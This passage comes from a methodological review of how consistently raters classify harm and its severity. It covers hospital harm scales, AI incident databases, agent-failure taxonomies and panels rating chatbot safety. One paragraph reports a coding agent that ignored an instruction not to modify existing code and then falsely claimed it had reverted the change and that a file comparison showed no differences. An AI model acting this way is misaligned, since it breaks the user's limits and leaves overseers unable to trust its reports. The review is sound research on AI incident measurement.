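The AHRQ scale was somewhat less reliable. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two surveys of hospital quality and safety managers, with kappas of 0.51 for version 1.1 and 0.47 for version 1.2. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on any one score. Respondents using version 1.2 had trouble telling moderate harm from the levels on either side of it.

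Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, gave nine raters (doctors, nurses and pharmacists) a standard training session and 400 cases. Kappa was again 0.51. They used a version of kappa that assumes random ratings would fall equally often on each level, so 0.51 on a five-level scale means that two raters agreed about 60% of the time. Raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. More experience didn't consistently help.

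The lowest result comes from *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals. Its questionnaire followed the AHRQ study but used seven levels adapted from the NCC MERP index, so it doesn't test either scale as written. The study also didn't train the nurses to use these levels.

| Study | Scale | Raters | Cases | Kappa |
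|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* | NCC MERP, nine categories | 101 | 27 | 0.61 |
| *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* | AHRQ 1.1 and 1.2 | Managers at 89 and 102 organisations | 9 | 0.51 and 0.47 |
| Anatchkova and colleagues | AHRQ | 9 | 400 | 0.51 |
| Lee and colleagues | Seven levels, adapted | 287 | 9 | 0.21 |

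Based on the published counts, two of the Korean nurses picked at random would have chosen the same level 36% of the time. Their most striking disagreement was over a mislabelled specimen, which 110 nurses rated as moderate harm and 103 as a "sentinel event", the level for errors that may have contributed to a death.

### Merging the levels

Raters usually agree more about harm when researchers merge levels of the scale. On the NCC MERP index, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.74 when researchers reduced the nine categories to six. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, Kunac, Reith and colleagues had three health professionals rate medication events among hospitalised children. Kappa for seriousness was between 0.06 and 0.34 on a seven-point scale, but 0.50 when raters chose only between serious and not serious.

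The Korean counts give a similar result. Kappa rises from 0.21 to 0.50 when the levels are merged into two groups, the top two levels and the rest. But 59% of the nurses put the mislabelled specimen in the top group, and 44% put the allergic reaction to contrast dye there. Two nurses would still agree on each of those cases only about half the time, because merging removes only the disagreements within each group.

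### Whether there was any harm to rate

Someone has to decide whether harm occurred before anyone can rate it. Kunac and colleagues found good agreement on whether a drug had harmed a child (kappa 0.73), but lower agreement on whether the event was preventable. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports a kappa of 0.74 for whether a drug had caused harm when one expert team reviewed the same 25 patients' records twice, a year apart. The kappa between different raters was only 0.24.

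*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* reports 92.9% agreement between general practitioners (GPs) on whether 3,447 cases contained avoidable harm, and a kappa of 0.12. Given these figures, chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. If the reviewers found harm equally often, each found it in about 4% of cases, and the other reviewer agreed on only about one in six of those. When a GP proposed harm, the researchers often saw poor care that had not caused harm.

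### Differences between these fields and AI

In the US Navy, a board investigates an aviation accident before anyone codes its causes. According to O'Connor, the board includes at least a trained safety officer, a flight surgeon, experts on maintenance and on operations, and a senior officer in charge. AI incidents rarely get a similar investigation. The CSET annotators were trained in their taxonomy, but they weren't investigators and couldn't question the people involved.

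Aviation boards and hospital reviewers can also consult maintenance logs and patient charts made at the time, whereas AIID raters mostly have press reports. Better access would help, but the medical studies show that raters can read the same chart and still disagree about whether anything harmed the patient. A full file of evidence did not make the nanocodes reliable either. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) gave collected evidence to 30 groups of student safety officers, who worked together as an accident board would. Burnham counts that study among those that found the causal codes unreliable.

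An air crash or an operation on the wrong part of the body also has a date, a place and identifiable victims. So do some AI incidents, including the Tempe crash. But a hiring system may unfairly reject applicants for months, and many of them will never know the rejection was unfair. Raters then have to decide where the incident begins and ends, and whose losses to include, before they can choose a severity level. The studies of harm scales gave every rater the same ready-made case, so their kappas don't measure disagreement over those decisions.

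## Independent coding of AI incidents and agent failures into categories

The AIID's editors must decide where an incident begins and ends before anyone can label it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes four sources of ambiguity that make this difficult.

| Source of ambiguity | What is hard to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | When the harm began, and whether it has ended | A disinformation campaign that keeps changing its content |
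| Repeated events | Whether similar failures are one incident or many | A US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Societal harm | Whether anybody in particular suffered harm | YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud content mostly to people who already doubted the result |
| Missing facts | What the system did, and whether the harm would have happened without it | A company that has lost the system's logs |

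### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the whole Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident, number 101. Officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations caused severe financial hardship, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

The incident has no definite start or end. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process, and the effects on a child in foster care don't stop when officials withdraw an accusation. The editors recorded the scandal as one incident, so it counts the same in a chart as a minor car crash. They could also have recorded each family as a separate incident. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to very different counts.

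The harm to individual families is clear, unlike the alleged damage to political debate in the YouTube case. How far the algorithm caused that harm is harder to determine, because a rater has to judge what officials would have done without it, and no document can fully establish that.

Written rules remove some of this ambiguity. Under the definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, CSET annotators enter the year of the earliest harm. Without a precise date, they estimate the year if the sources give a basis for it, and otherwise leave the field blank. Two careful annotators could still estimate different years for the Dutch case, or one could estimate a year while the other leaves the field blank.

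The AIID has proposed recording a failure as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same cause, similar harms and the same AI system. To apply this to Tesla crashes, an editor would need to know what caused each one, for example that one car braked unexpectedly and another misread a signal, but crash reports often lack that detail.

Missing facts affect a large share of incidents. CSET annotators coded 100 incidents under their early scheme by whether each had caused harm or was a near miss. The AI Incident Database shows 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 marked "unclear/unknown". Two annotators who both choose "unclear" agree, and may well be right, but their labels don't show whether the incident caused harm.

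### Double coding without a published figure

The AIID publishes each CSET annotator's labels separately, so anyone could calculate how often the two annotators assigned to each incident agree. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that CSET reduced the variation between annotators by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and procedures, but could not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The paper gives no kappa or percentage agreement, and it is unclear whether anyone has calculated either. The taxonomy covered 214 incidents when the paper was written, which would be a large sample for this field.

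Anyone who did the calculation would have to check whether the separate labels are the annotators' first answers, because some annotators may have changed a label during CSET's review.

The fields also depend on one another. Annotators answer eight questions about the setting, then use the answers to judge whether harm was to be expected there. They also use earlier answers about the AI, the chain of events and the victim to rate tangible harm. A disagreement on an early question could therefore cause disagreements in later fields.

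At least one published definition contradicts itself. One field records whether the incident was a test by developers in operational conditions, such as Uber's road test in Tempe. By its definition, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions. Neither instruction covers a road test, so a literal reader would have to answer "maybe". The annotators may have used a corrected version in CSET's separate guide, but an outsider who relied on the database's page would get this field wrong.

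Tangible and intangible harm would also need separate results, because in a single average, good agreement on injuries and deaths might obscure poor agreement on intangible harm. Tangible harm involves observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms, and the editors say it is hard to know whether such harm happened or only could have.

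The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents, has a harm taxonomy whose developers did calculate agreement. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), volunteers sorted harms into nine types and 69 narrower categories. Between February and April 2024, they produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They could list as many harms as they found, and marked each as actual or potential.

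A purpose-built tool calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. The paper treats the average alpha as a performance indicator that should rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves, but its account of the testing gives no values. It also doesn't explain how the tool calculated alpha for a single incident, which makes sense only if each possible harm counts as a separate item.

Even a rising alpha would be hard to interpret. The volunteers compared their answers, discussed contentious definitions and revised the taxonomy each week to increase consensus, so agreement could improve because the definitions became clearer or because the volunteers learned how their colleagues read them. Testing the taxonomy on newcomers would help separate these explanations, but Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tried it.

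Two volunteers could reasonably apply the taxonomy to the Dutch scandal in different ways. One might list loss of benefits, discrimination, financial loss and loss of due process. The other might replace loss of due process with trauma. They would then share three of the five labels used, a Jaccard index of 0.60.

### Agreement on sets of labels

Two published studies report a Jaccard index for real incidents. One, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), tested a form for reporting attacks on AI systems, which has since become the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Three of the form's authors tagged five incidents from existing databases. The index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. If two raters apply the same number of tags, an index of 0.71 means that they share about 83% of them.

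The researchers call this good agreement, but the index isn't corrected for chance and five incidents are very few. Their account of the disagreements is more informative. They differed most on how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, and they know of no standard procedure for deciding this. Written guidelines might solve the first problem, but the second partly reflects a gap in technical knowledge that better wording can't fill.

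The larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), classifies responses to AI incidents rather than the failures themselves. The researchers drew up 32 categories, including investigation, court action and denial. A language model first reduced each news article to a list of reported actions. Two annotators then assigned up to five categories to each of 300 lists, without seeing each other's answers or the categories the model had chosen.

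The published totals imply that one annotator assigned 1,083 labels and the other 1,265, with 931 in common. Agreement looks excellent by some measures and poor by others.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching yes-or-no decisions, over all 32 categories | 95% |
| Pooled Cohen's kappa | 0.76 |
| Mean Jaccard index per record | 0.68 |
| Pooled Jaccard index | 0.66 |
| Records with identical sets of labels | 27% |

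The 95% agreement is high because the annotators used only about four of the 32 categories per record, so most of their matches are categories they left out. The Jaccard index does not count these matches. The pooled index is slightly below the mean because it gives more weight to records with many labels.

One annotator assigned more labels than the other, which explains part of the disagreement. Even if that annotator's labels had included all 1,083 of the other's, the pooled Jaccard index would have been only 0.86. The further drop to 0.66 comes from the annotators choosing different categories.

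Agreement also varied greatly by category. The lowest kappa was 0.17, for "conflict of interest protections". The published figures fit only one set of counts, in which one annotator used the category for three records, the other used it for eight, and they overlapped on one record. They agreed on 97% of the 300 records because both rarely used the category. A chart of one annotator's labels would show almost three times as many of these responses as a chart of the other's, although the study's pooled kappa is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

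The annotators received the category names and some general instructions, but not the researchers' rules for borderline cases, which would probably have helped. Those rules also conflict in places, including on regulators' fines, which are common enough for the conflict to matter. One rule assigns such a fine to "regulatory, policy and legal mandates" alone, while a worked example gives it a second label, for financial remedies.

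The task was easier than coding whole articles in that the annotators didn't have to find the actions themselves. The aviation raters likewise received causes already extracted from accident reports. If the language model that listed the actions had overlooked a lawsuit, both annotators would have left out court action and been counted as agreeing. The researchers checked the model's lists separately and acknowledge that agreement between annotators doesn't show the lists were complete.

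They also selected records so that rare categories appeared more often than in the databases. This tests those categories better, but the overall figures might differ for a random sample of incidents.

### Failures of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files and running commands. Studies of their failures tend to report much higher agreement. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected complaints about coding assistants from GitHub, a site where developers share software and report faults. They sorted the resulting 547 safety failures into 33 types of risk.

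The first author drafted the categories from earlier research and 118 of the complaints. Two more annotators then coded 100 complaints jointly as training before working independently on two further sets, of 30 and 39 complaints. Cohen's kappa between their answers and the first author's was 0.93 and 1.00.

These results suggest that people can learn the scheme well from 100 examples, but they don't show that someone with only the written definitions would reach the same answers. In one complaint, a developer told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, falsely reported that it had reversed the change, and said that a comparison of the files showed no differences.

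Al Hasan and Biswas use this complaint as an example of both violating a constraint and "deception", which they define as an unsupported claim about an action. But a rater could reasonably count a false report of a file comparison as "fabrication", which covers forged evidence such as fake terminal logs. "False assurance", for flawed work presented with confidence, could also apply. In joint training, raters would learn which reading the first author prefers.

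Annotators could give a complaint several labels, but Cohen's kappa compares one label per item. The researchers must have calculated kappa separately for each category or simplified the labels in some way. They don't say which in their description of the method, or whether the two kappas include the annotators' severity ratings.

The earlier decision about which complaints counted as safety failures had a large effect on the results. Language models narrowed 16,586 complaints to 789 candidates, and the first author and the two annotators then removed 242 of these as ordinary bugs, setup errors or feature requests. Whether a complaint describes a safety failure or a bug is often a matter of judgement. The reported kappas measure agreement on how to classify the failures, and the account of the screening gives no separate figure for agreement on which complaints counted as failures.

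Agreement was similarly high for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, divided failures into 14 types and reported a kappa of 0.88. They reached this figure through rounds of annotation in which they discussed disagreements and revised definitions, so it measures agreement among people who had helped shape the taxonomy.

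### A kappa of 1.00 on 20 incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), two raters agreed on all 20 incidents they both classified, using a scheme of six classes for failures of language models in everyday use, such as infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 composites invented from anonymised company failures. The second rater classified 20 incidents using only the class definitions and the descriptions.

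The second rater was an engineer at Meta who specialises in evaluating language models and wrote a paper on silent failures that Bajaj cites. Bajaj discloses this connection and reports that the rater hadn't seen or discussed any labels beforehand. But two specialists who write about the same problem probably share ideas about what causes it, so a compliance officer or journalist with the same definitions might classify the incidents differently.

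The raters even agreed on four cases that Bajaj considers ambiguous. In one type of case, a language model invents legal citations, which could count as a model fault or a compliance failure. Both raters chose compliance failure. Bajaj sees the agreement as strong evidence that the classes are clear. However, the paper elsewhere explicitly places invented citations under safety and compliance, so the agreement on these citations may come from that rule rather than from a shared approach to hard cases.

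The descriptions may also have made the classes easy to recognise. Bajaj wrote a simple keyword program that uses only the incidents' titles and descriptions, and it assigns 49 of the 50 incidents to the same class as Bajaj did. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents, so this isn't a fair test of the program, but it suggests that the wording often points to the class.

Even with ideal raters, 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%, as calculated earlier. The evidence for each class is much weaker, because the sample covered five classes with an average of four incidents each, and four matches out of four are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 53%. The sample didn't include the sixth class, operational failures, because all its examples were invented.

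The test also didn't cover the label behind the paper's main finding. Bajaj reports that 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) were "silent", meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the failure through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. The second rater classified only the type of failure, so the kappa of 1.00 provides no evidence about the 53%, which is based on one person's reading of the incidents.

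### Why the highest figures are hard to generalise

| Study | Raters | Items | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET coding in the AIID | Two annotators per incident | 214 incidents | None reported | None reported |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Volunteers who developed the scheme | 39 incidents | Krippendorff's alpha | No values reported |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Three authors of the scheme | 5 incidents | Mean Jaccard index | 0.71 |
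| Popchanovska and colleagues | Two annotators | 300 lists of actions | Pooled Jaccard index; pooled kappa | 0.66; 0.76 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Two trained annotators, compared with the first author | 30 and 39 complaints | Cohen's kappa | 0.93 and 1.00 |
| Bajaj | The author and a specialist whose work the paper cites | 20 incidents | Cohen's kappa | 1.00 |

These results are not a sound basis for ranking the schemes. The same 300 lists yield 0.66 or 0.76 depending on the measure, and choosing one of six classes is easier than choosing up to five of 32. In several of these studies, the way the researchers organised the coding probably raised the figure.

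People who write a taxonomy know more about it than they put in the definitions, such as why they separated two categories and which examples they had in mind. The three people who wrote the security form could draw on months of discussion when they tagged five incidents, while a company filling in the form for a regulator would have only the text. The three disagreed most about harm, and the two with less background in it probably give a better idea of how ordinary users would cope.

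Joint training teaches raters some of this unwritten knowledge, which is a good reason to train them. The resulting kappa is a fair estimate of agreement among future raters with the same training. In aviation, workshop-trained raters agreed on the HFACS category about twice as often as self-taught air traffic controllers, although the two studies also used different material. A kappa from trained annotators may therefore greatly overestimate agreement in a database that anyone can contribute to.

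Training can also teach annotators to copy one person. Al Hasan and Biswas used the first author's labels as the baseline. If the first author consistently misread a category, annotators who learned the same reading would score 1.00, and only someone outside the team could notice the mistake.

Early discussion raises the reported figure most directly when researchers calculate agreement afterwards on the cases they discussed. Suppose two raters sort 100 agent failures into five equally common categories and independently agree on 76. Chance agreement is 0.20, so kappa is 0.70. They then discuss the 24 disagreements and settle 15, which raises their agreement to 91 cases and kappa to 0.89. The discussion would not make a new rater with the same written definitions any more likely to agree with them.

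Researchers can avoid this by testing the revised definitions on new cases. Bieringer and colleagues partly did this. Two of them coded 16 incidents and changed the questions and explanations in response, and three then tagged five incidents with the improved version. The second round tested the revised form, but the raters were still its authors. The AIAAIC volunteers also worked in rounds, but without alpha values for each round, readers can't tell whether the revisions carried over to incidents the volunteers hadn't yet discussed.

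After the initial tests, Al Hasan and Biswas's annotators coded the remaining complaints independently. When two disagreed, the third led a meeting until all three agreed on a label. The researchers don't report how many complaints needed a meeting, so readers can't tell from the final counts which categories the annotators often disagreed about.

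## Agreement on how severe an AI harm is

Raters who agree on what went wrong can still disagree about how bad it was. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two experts rate the severity of the same AI incidents, their weighted kappa was only 0.31. The Initiative uses this figure as the baseline when it says its tracker's classifier agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

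### The two reviewers in the MIT pilot

The pilot used ten incidents from the AIID. The initiative chose one from each of MIT's seven risk domains, then a second from each of the three most common domains (discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and independently labelled each incident under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the language models and couldn't use outside information or anything they already knew about the incident.

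| Taxonomy | Ratings per incident | Total ratings | Weighted kappa between the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 10, one for each type of harm | 100 | 0.31 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 1 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Cause | 3 | 30 | Not suitable, unordered |
| Risk domain | 1 | 10 | Not suitable, unordered |
| Risk subdomain | 1 | 10 | Not suitable, unordered |

For the unordered taxonomies, the initiative measured agreement as the percentage of exact matches. With ten incidents, changing one label moves the percentage by ten points, and a match on seven of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The weighted kappa of 0.56 for the EU risk level also comes from only ten pairs of ratings, and the initiative warns that weighted kappa is even more sensitive to a single change.

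On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.31 is "fair" and 0.56 is "moderate". Quadratic weights give generous credit for near misses, so 0.31 is a worse result than it would be under stricter weights. Several language models matched or beat 0.31 without any changes to their instructions, but that is a low bar because the two people often disagreed.

The reviewers later discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The 0.31 was calculated from their answers before that discussion, so it measures independent agreement.

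### A hundred ratings from ten incidents

The 100 severity ratings all come from the same ten incidents, so they are not 100 independent observations. A reviewer who believes an allegation in the reports may rate several types of harm higher than a colleague who doubts it, so that one difference of opinion produces several disagreements.

Suppose two reviewers each make 100 ratings, of which 90 are 1 ("negligible") and ten are 3 ("substantial"), but they both give a 3 in only four cases. They agree on 88 ratings, and weighted kappa is 0.33. If six of their 12 disagreements come from one incident, in which the first reviewer saw six kinds of substantial harm and the second saw none, kappa would be 0.54 without that incident.

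If ratings of the same incident had a correlation of 0.2, the average of all 100 ratings would be only about as precise as an average of 36 independent ratings, by the usual correction for clustered data (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). To get a fair interval for kappa, researchers should resample whole incidents instead of single ratings, though the interval would still be rough with only ten incidents. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used this kind of resampling with chatbot conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

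When most ratings are "negligible", kappa depends mostly on the few where at least one reviewer saw harm, as with the rare severe labels discussed earlier. If both reviewers in the invented example had rated one of their four shared 3s as a 4, kappa would rise to 0.41 and its description would change from "fair" to "moderate", although they would still disagree about the same 12 ratings.

Some types of harm are even more lopsided than this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has reported only one incident with direct environmental damage above "negligible". Pooling such a type with others can also raise kappa. The count of 100 suggests that the initiative pooled all ten types of harm, in which case the reviewers got credit for knowing that AI incidents rarely damage the environment. Suppose both reviewers always rate five types "negligible", and for each of the other five they each pick a fifth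 of the incidents at random and call them "substantial". Within each type they agree no more often than chance would predict, but the pooled kappa would be about 0.11. Calculating kappa separately for each type would avoid this.

Kappa can also be low when nearly everything is harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests chatbots in the role of counsellor. Two experts judged whether each of 100 conversations was harmful, and the researchers compared these judgements with a language model's severity ratings, counting level 2 or above as harmful. The experts and the model agreed on 78% to 87% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, probably because most of the conversations came from categories of unsafe behaviour. The researchers call the alignment strong and point out that the model caught over 91% of the harmful cases, but a model that called every conversation harmful would have caught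 all of them.

### A case of extortion on the severity scale

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors AI incidents reported in the news. One entry describes six people arrested in Hyderabad for using deepfake videos and altered photographs to extort money from a state legislator. They threatened to circulate the images and ruin the legislator's reputation, demanded 50 million rupees (roughly $500,000), and collected 500,000 rupees (roughly $5,000).

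MIT FutureTech, a research group, published the full wording of a five-level scale that it used in a survey of experts. The scale covers the same ten types of harm that Mylius described, although the pilot's wording may differ. The table applies this scale to the extortion case.

| Type of harm | Defensible ratings | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, infrastructure, property, environmental, differential treatment | 1 | Nothing, since the report mentions no such harm |
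| Financial loss | 1 or 2 | Whether to count the money paid or the money demanded |
| Toxic or malicious content | 2 or 3 | Whether harassment of one person is enough for level 3 |
| Human and civil rights | 1 or 2 | Whether a serious violation can reach level 2 with only one victim |
| Democratic norms | 1 or 2 | Whether blackmailing a legislator is more than a "minor" violation |
| Privacy | 1 or 2 | Whether a faked image exposes "identifiable data" |

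The financial question has a clearer answer than the others because the scale refers to "direct financial loss", and $5,000 is below the $10,000 needed for level 2. A rater who chose level 2 because of the $500,000 demand would be rating a loss that nearly happened.

For malicious content, level 3 runs from "targeted harassment to incitement to violence affecting thousands". If "affecting thousands" applies only to incitement, the extortion belongs at level 3. If it also applies to harassment, level 2 is the closest fit. The wording on rights causes a similar problem. Level 1 stops at "limited restrictions" and level 2 describes severe restrictions "affecting thousands", so a severe violation of one person's rights has no obvious level.

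Two careful raters could therefore disagree on five of the ten types of harm while agreeing on all the facts. How they rated malicious content would matter most if they had to give the incident one overall rating. In the survey, experts used the highest level when several types of harm were possible. Under that rule, the extortion would be either "minor" or "substantial", and "substantial" is also the level for 1 to 99 deaths.

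The ten types leave out the reputational and psychological damage that the OECD entry lists alongside the financial harm. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. But the pilot's reviewers rated only the original ten types, so the 0.31 does not measure agreement on these additions.

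### Deaths, dollars and rights

Raters have little to disagree about when they know how many people died. One death is level 3 on the FutureTech scale, whatever the rater thinks of the company involved. Financial losses are almost as easy to rate, but the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion, where level 4 ends, and $100 billion, where level 5 starts.

Harm to rights and democratic norms is harder to score because the levels differ mainly in their adjectives. Level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination", level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination", and level 4 is "systemic oppression". A rater could easily argue that systemic discrimination is widespread by definition. Psychological harm is also hard to score, because a press report may not mention the victim's state of mind.

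CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent than data on intangible harm, and the limited evidence from incidents is consistent with this. In spot-checks of an early version of the tracker, Mylius estimated that the language model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, more often for qualitative harms than for those with numerical limits. These checks don't show how often two people would differ.

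Numerical thresholds can help raters agree without making their ratings better. The privacy scale, for example, has thresholds at 1,000 and a million people, so two raters would easily agree that a leak affecting 2,000 people is level 3 and one affecting 900 is level 2. But if the larger leak contained email addresses and the smaller one contained psychiatric records, many people would think the smaller leak was more severe.

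The choice of scale can affect a severity rating more than the choice of rater. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when the work should have cost about $30. They give this loss as an example of level 5, "critical", on their own five-point scale, but it would be "negligible" on the FutureTech scale.

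Both ratings make sense. A $2,400 bill is serious for one developer but trivial compared with the collapse of an economy, which is level 5 on the FutureTech scale. But Al Hasan and Biswas's finding that 326 of 547 failures were high or critical can't be compared with a chart from the MIT tracker, even if every rater applied both scales perfectly.

When a scale has a single overall rating, raters also have to compare different kinds of harm. Under the older CSET definitions in the AI Incident Database, "severe" covers both the death of a small number of people and a significant disruption of civil liberties across a region or country. Raters who don't think these are equally bad have to choose between the written definition and their own view.

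### Large panels rating chatbots and images

With two raters per incident, it's hard to tell whether they disagree as individuals or because they are different kinds of people. Studies of AI model outputs have used much larger panels.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a yes to any of them made that person's rating of the conversation "unsafe". The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

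Trust and safety experts at the company also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Random mistakes are unlikely to be so one-sided. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they probably applied a stricter standard than the crowd.

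A majority vote can also hide a large minority. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. The larger panel gives a much more stable label, but 40% of people still disagree with it.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied severity more directly. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Each person rated about 50 of these pairs on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Inter-rater reliability was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured images that had already divided raters trained in safety policy.

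The researchers call demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints, but the differences between whole groups were small.

| Comparison | Chance of the higher rating, harm to oneself | Chance of the higher rating, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters compared with White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z compared with Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

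A value of 0.50 would mean no difference. All of these differences are statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses even tiny differences would be. Some narrower groups were more distinctive. Agreement among Black raters from Generation Z was 1.39 times their agreement with everyone else, the highest ratio of any group. But 1.39 times a reliability of 0.24 is only about 0.33. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people of the same gender, age group and ethnicity, and a rater's background is a poor guide to any single rating.

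Background may matter more for how people use the scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same images to check whether a higher score from a group meant that a violation was more likely. They tried two standards for what counts as a violation. The scores of East Asian and Latinx groups tracked severity least well when the standard was the judgements of raters trained in written guidelines. The scores of Black groups tracked it least well when the standard was the judgements of the rest of the crowd.

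Removing unreliable raters is difficult because the same people can look careless or perceptive depending on the standard they are judged against. Someone has to choose that standard before calculating reliability.

### Two panels of mental health experts

Researchers might hope that experts would agree where the public doesn't. Two recent studies of chatbots and mental health came to almost opposite results.

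| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, who all rated everything | Six clinicians, three per conversation |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 whole conversations |
| Rating | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, each with four categories |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback between batches |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 overall; about 0 for severity of harm | 0.77 |

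In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the psychiatrists rated replies that four language models had written to invented users with problems such as psychosis, addiction or suicidal thoughts. The paper's main statistic, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and was 0.19 for severity of harm.

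The psychiatrists' disagreement on severity is smaller than it looks. For each of the four models, their ratings were on average within about 0.55 points of their shared mean. Alpha can still be near zero if most replies get similar scores, as with the "negligible" ratings in the MIT pilot. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish between replies.

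The meaning of that 4.73 is unclear. The paper says 5 is the best score on every factor in the rubric, but the researchers interpret this psychiatrist's high severity score as more harm. If the rubric is described correctly, the psychiatrist considered the replies almost harmless, and the researchers have it backwards when they describe this person as the most worried about harm.

The researchers also emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That difference is probably real (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26) but small on a five-point scale.

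The paper's best evidence concerns a different factor, whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4, a gap that reflects their different standards rather than carelessness.

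Bentley and colleagues had decided what a good chatbot should do before their clinicians started rating. Under their rubric, a chatbot that never mentions being an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. A 30-item form listed the behaviours to look for, such as a direct question about suicidal thoughts or the details of a crisis line. The worst behaviour on a dimension determined that dimension's rating. The clinicians still had to judge what they read against these criteria.

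This probably explains much of the difference between the studies, though the clinicians also all worked for the company that had developed the test. Three clinicians rated each of 450 combinations of conversation and dimension, and they were unanimous on 336 (75%). Their most common disagreement, at 27.5% of mismatched pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

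Expertise seems to have helped. Each panel of three included a psychologist with a doctorate, and when the panel split two to one, the psychologist was the one who dissented only 6% of the time. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the figure would have been 33%. But the study had only two psychologists, so the result could reflect those two people rather than expertise in general.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

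Researchers draw different lessons from disagreement between raters. Bentley and colleagues treat theirs mainly as a sign that parts of the rubric need clarifying. The MIT initiative had its reviewers discuss their differences until they agreed. The best argument for this approach is that a severity score is supposed to describe the harm. If the score depends on who read the report, two similar incidents can get different scores, and a company could look safer than its competitor just because its rater was more lenient.

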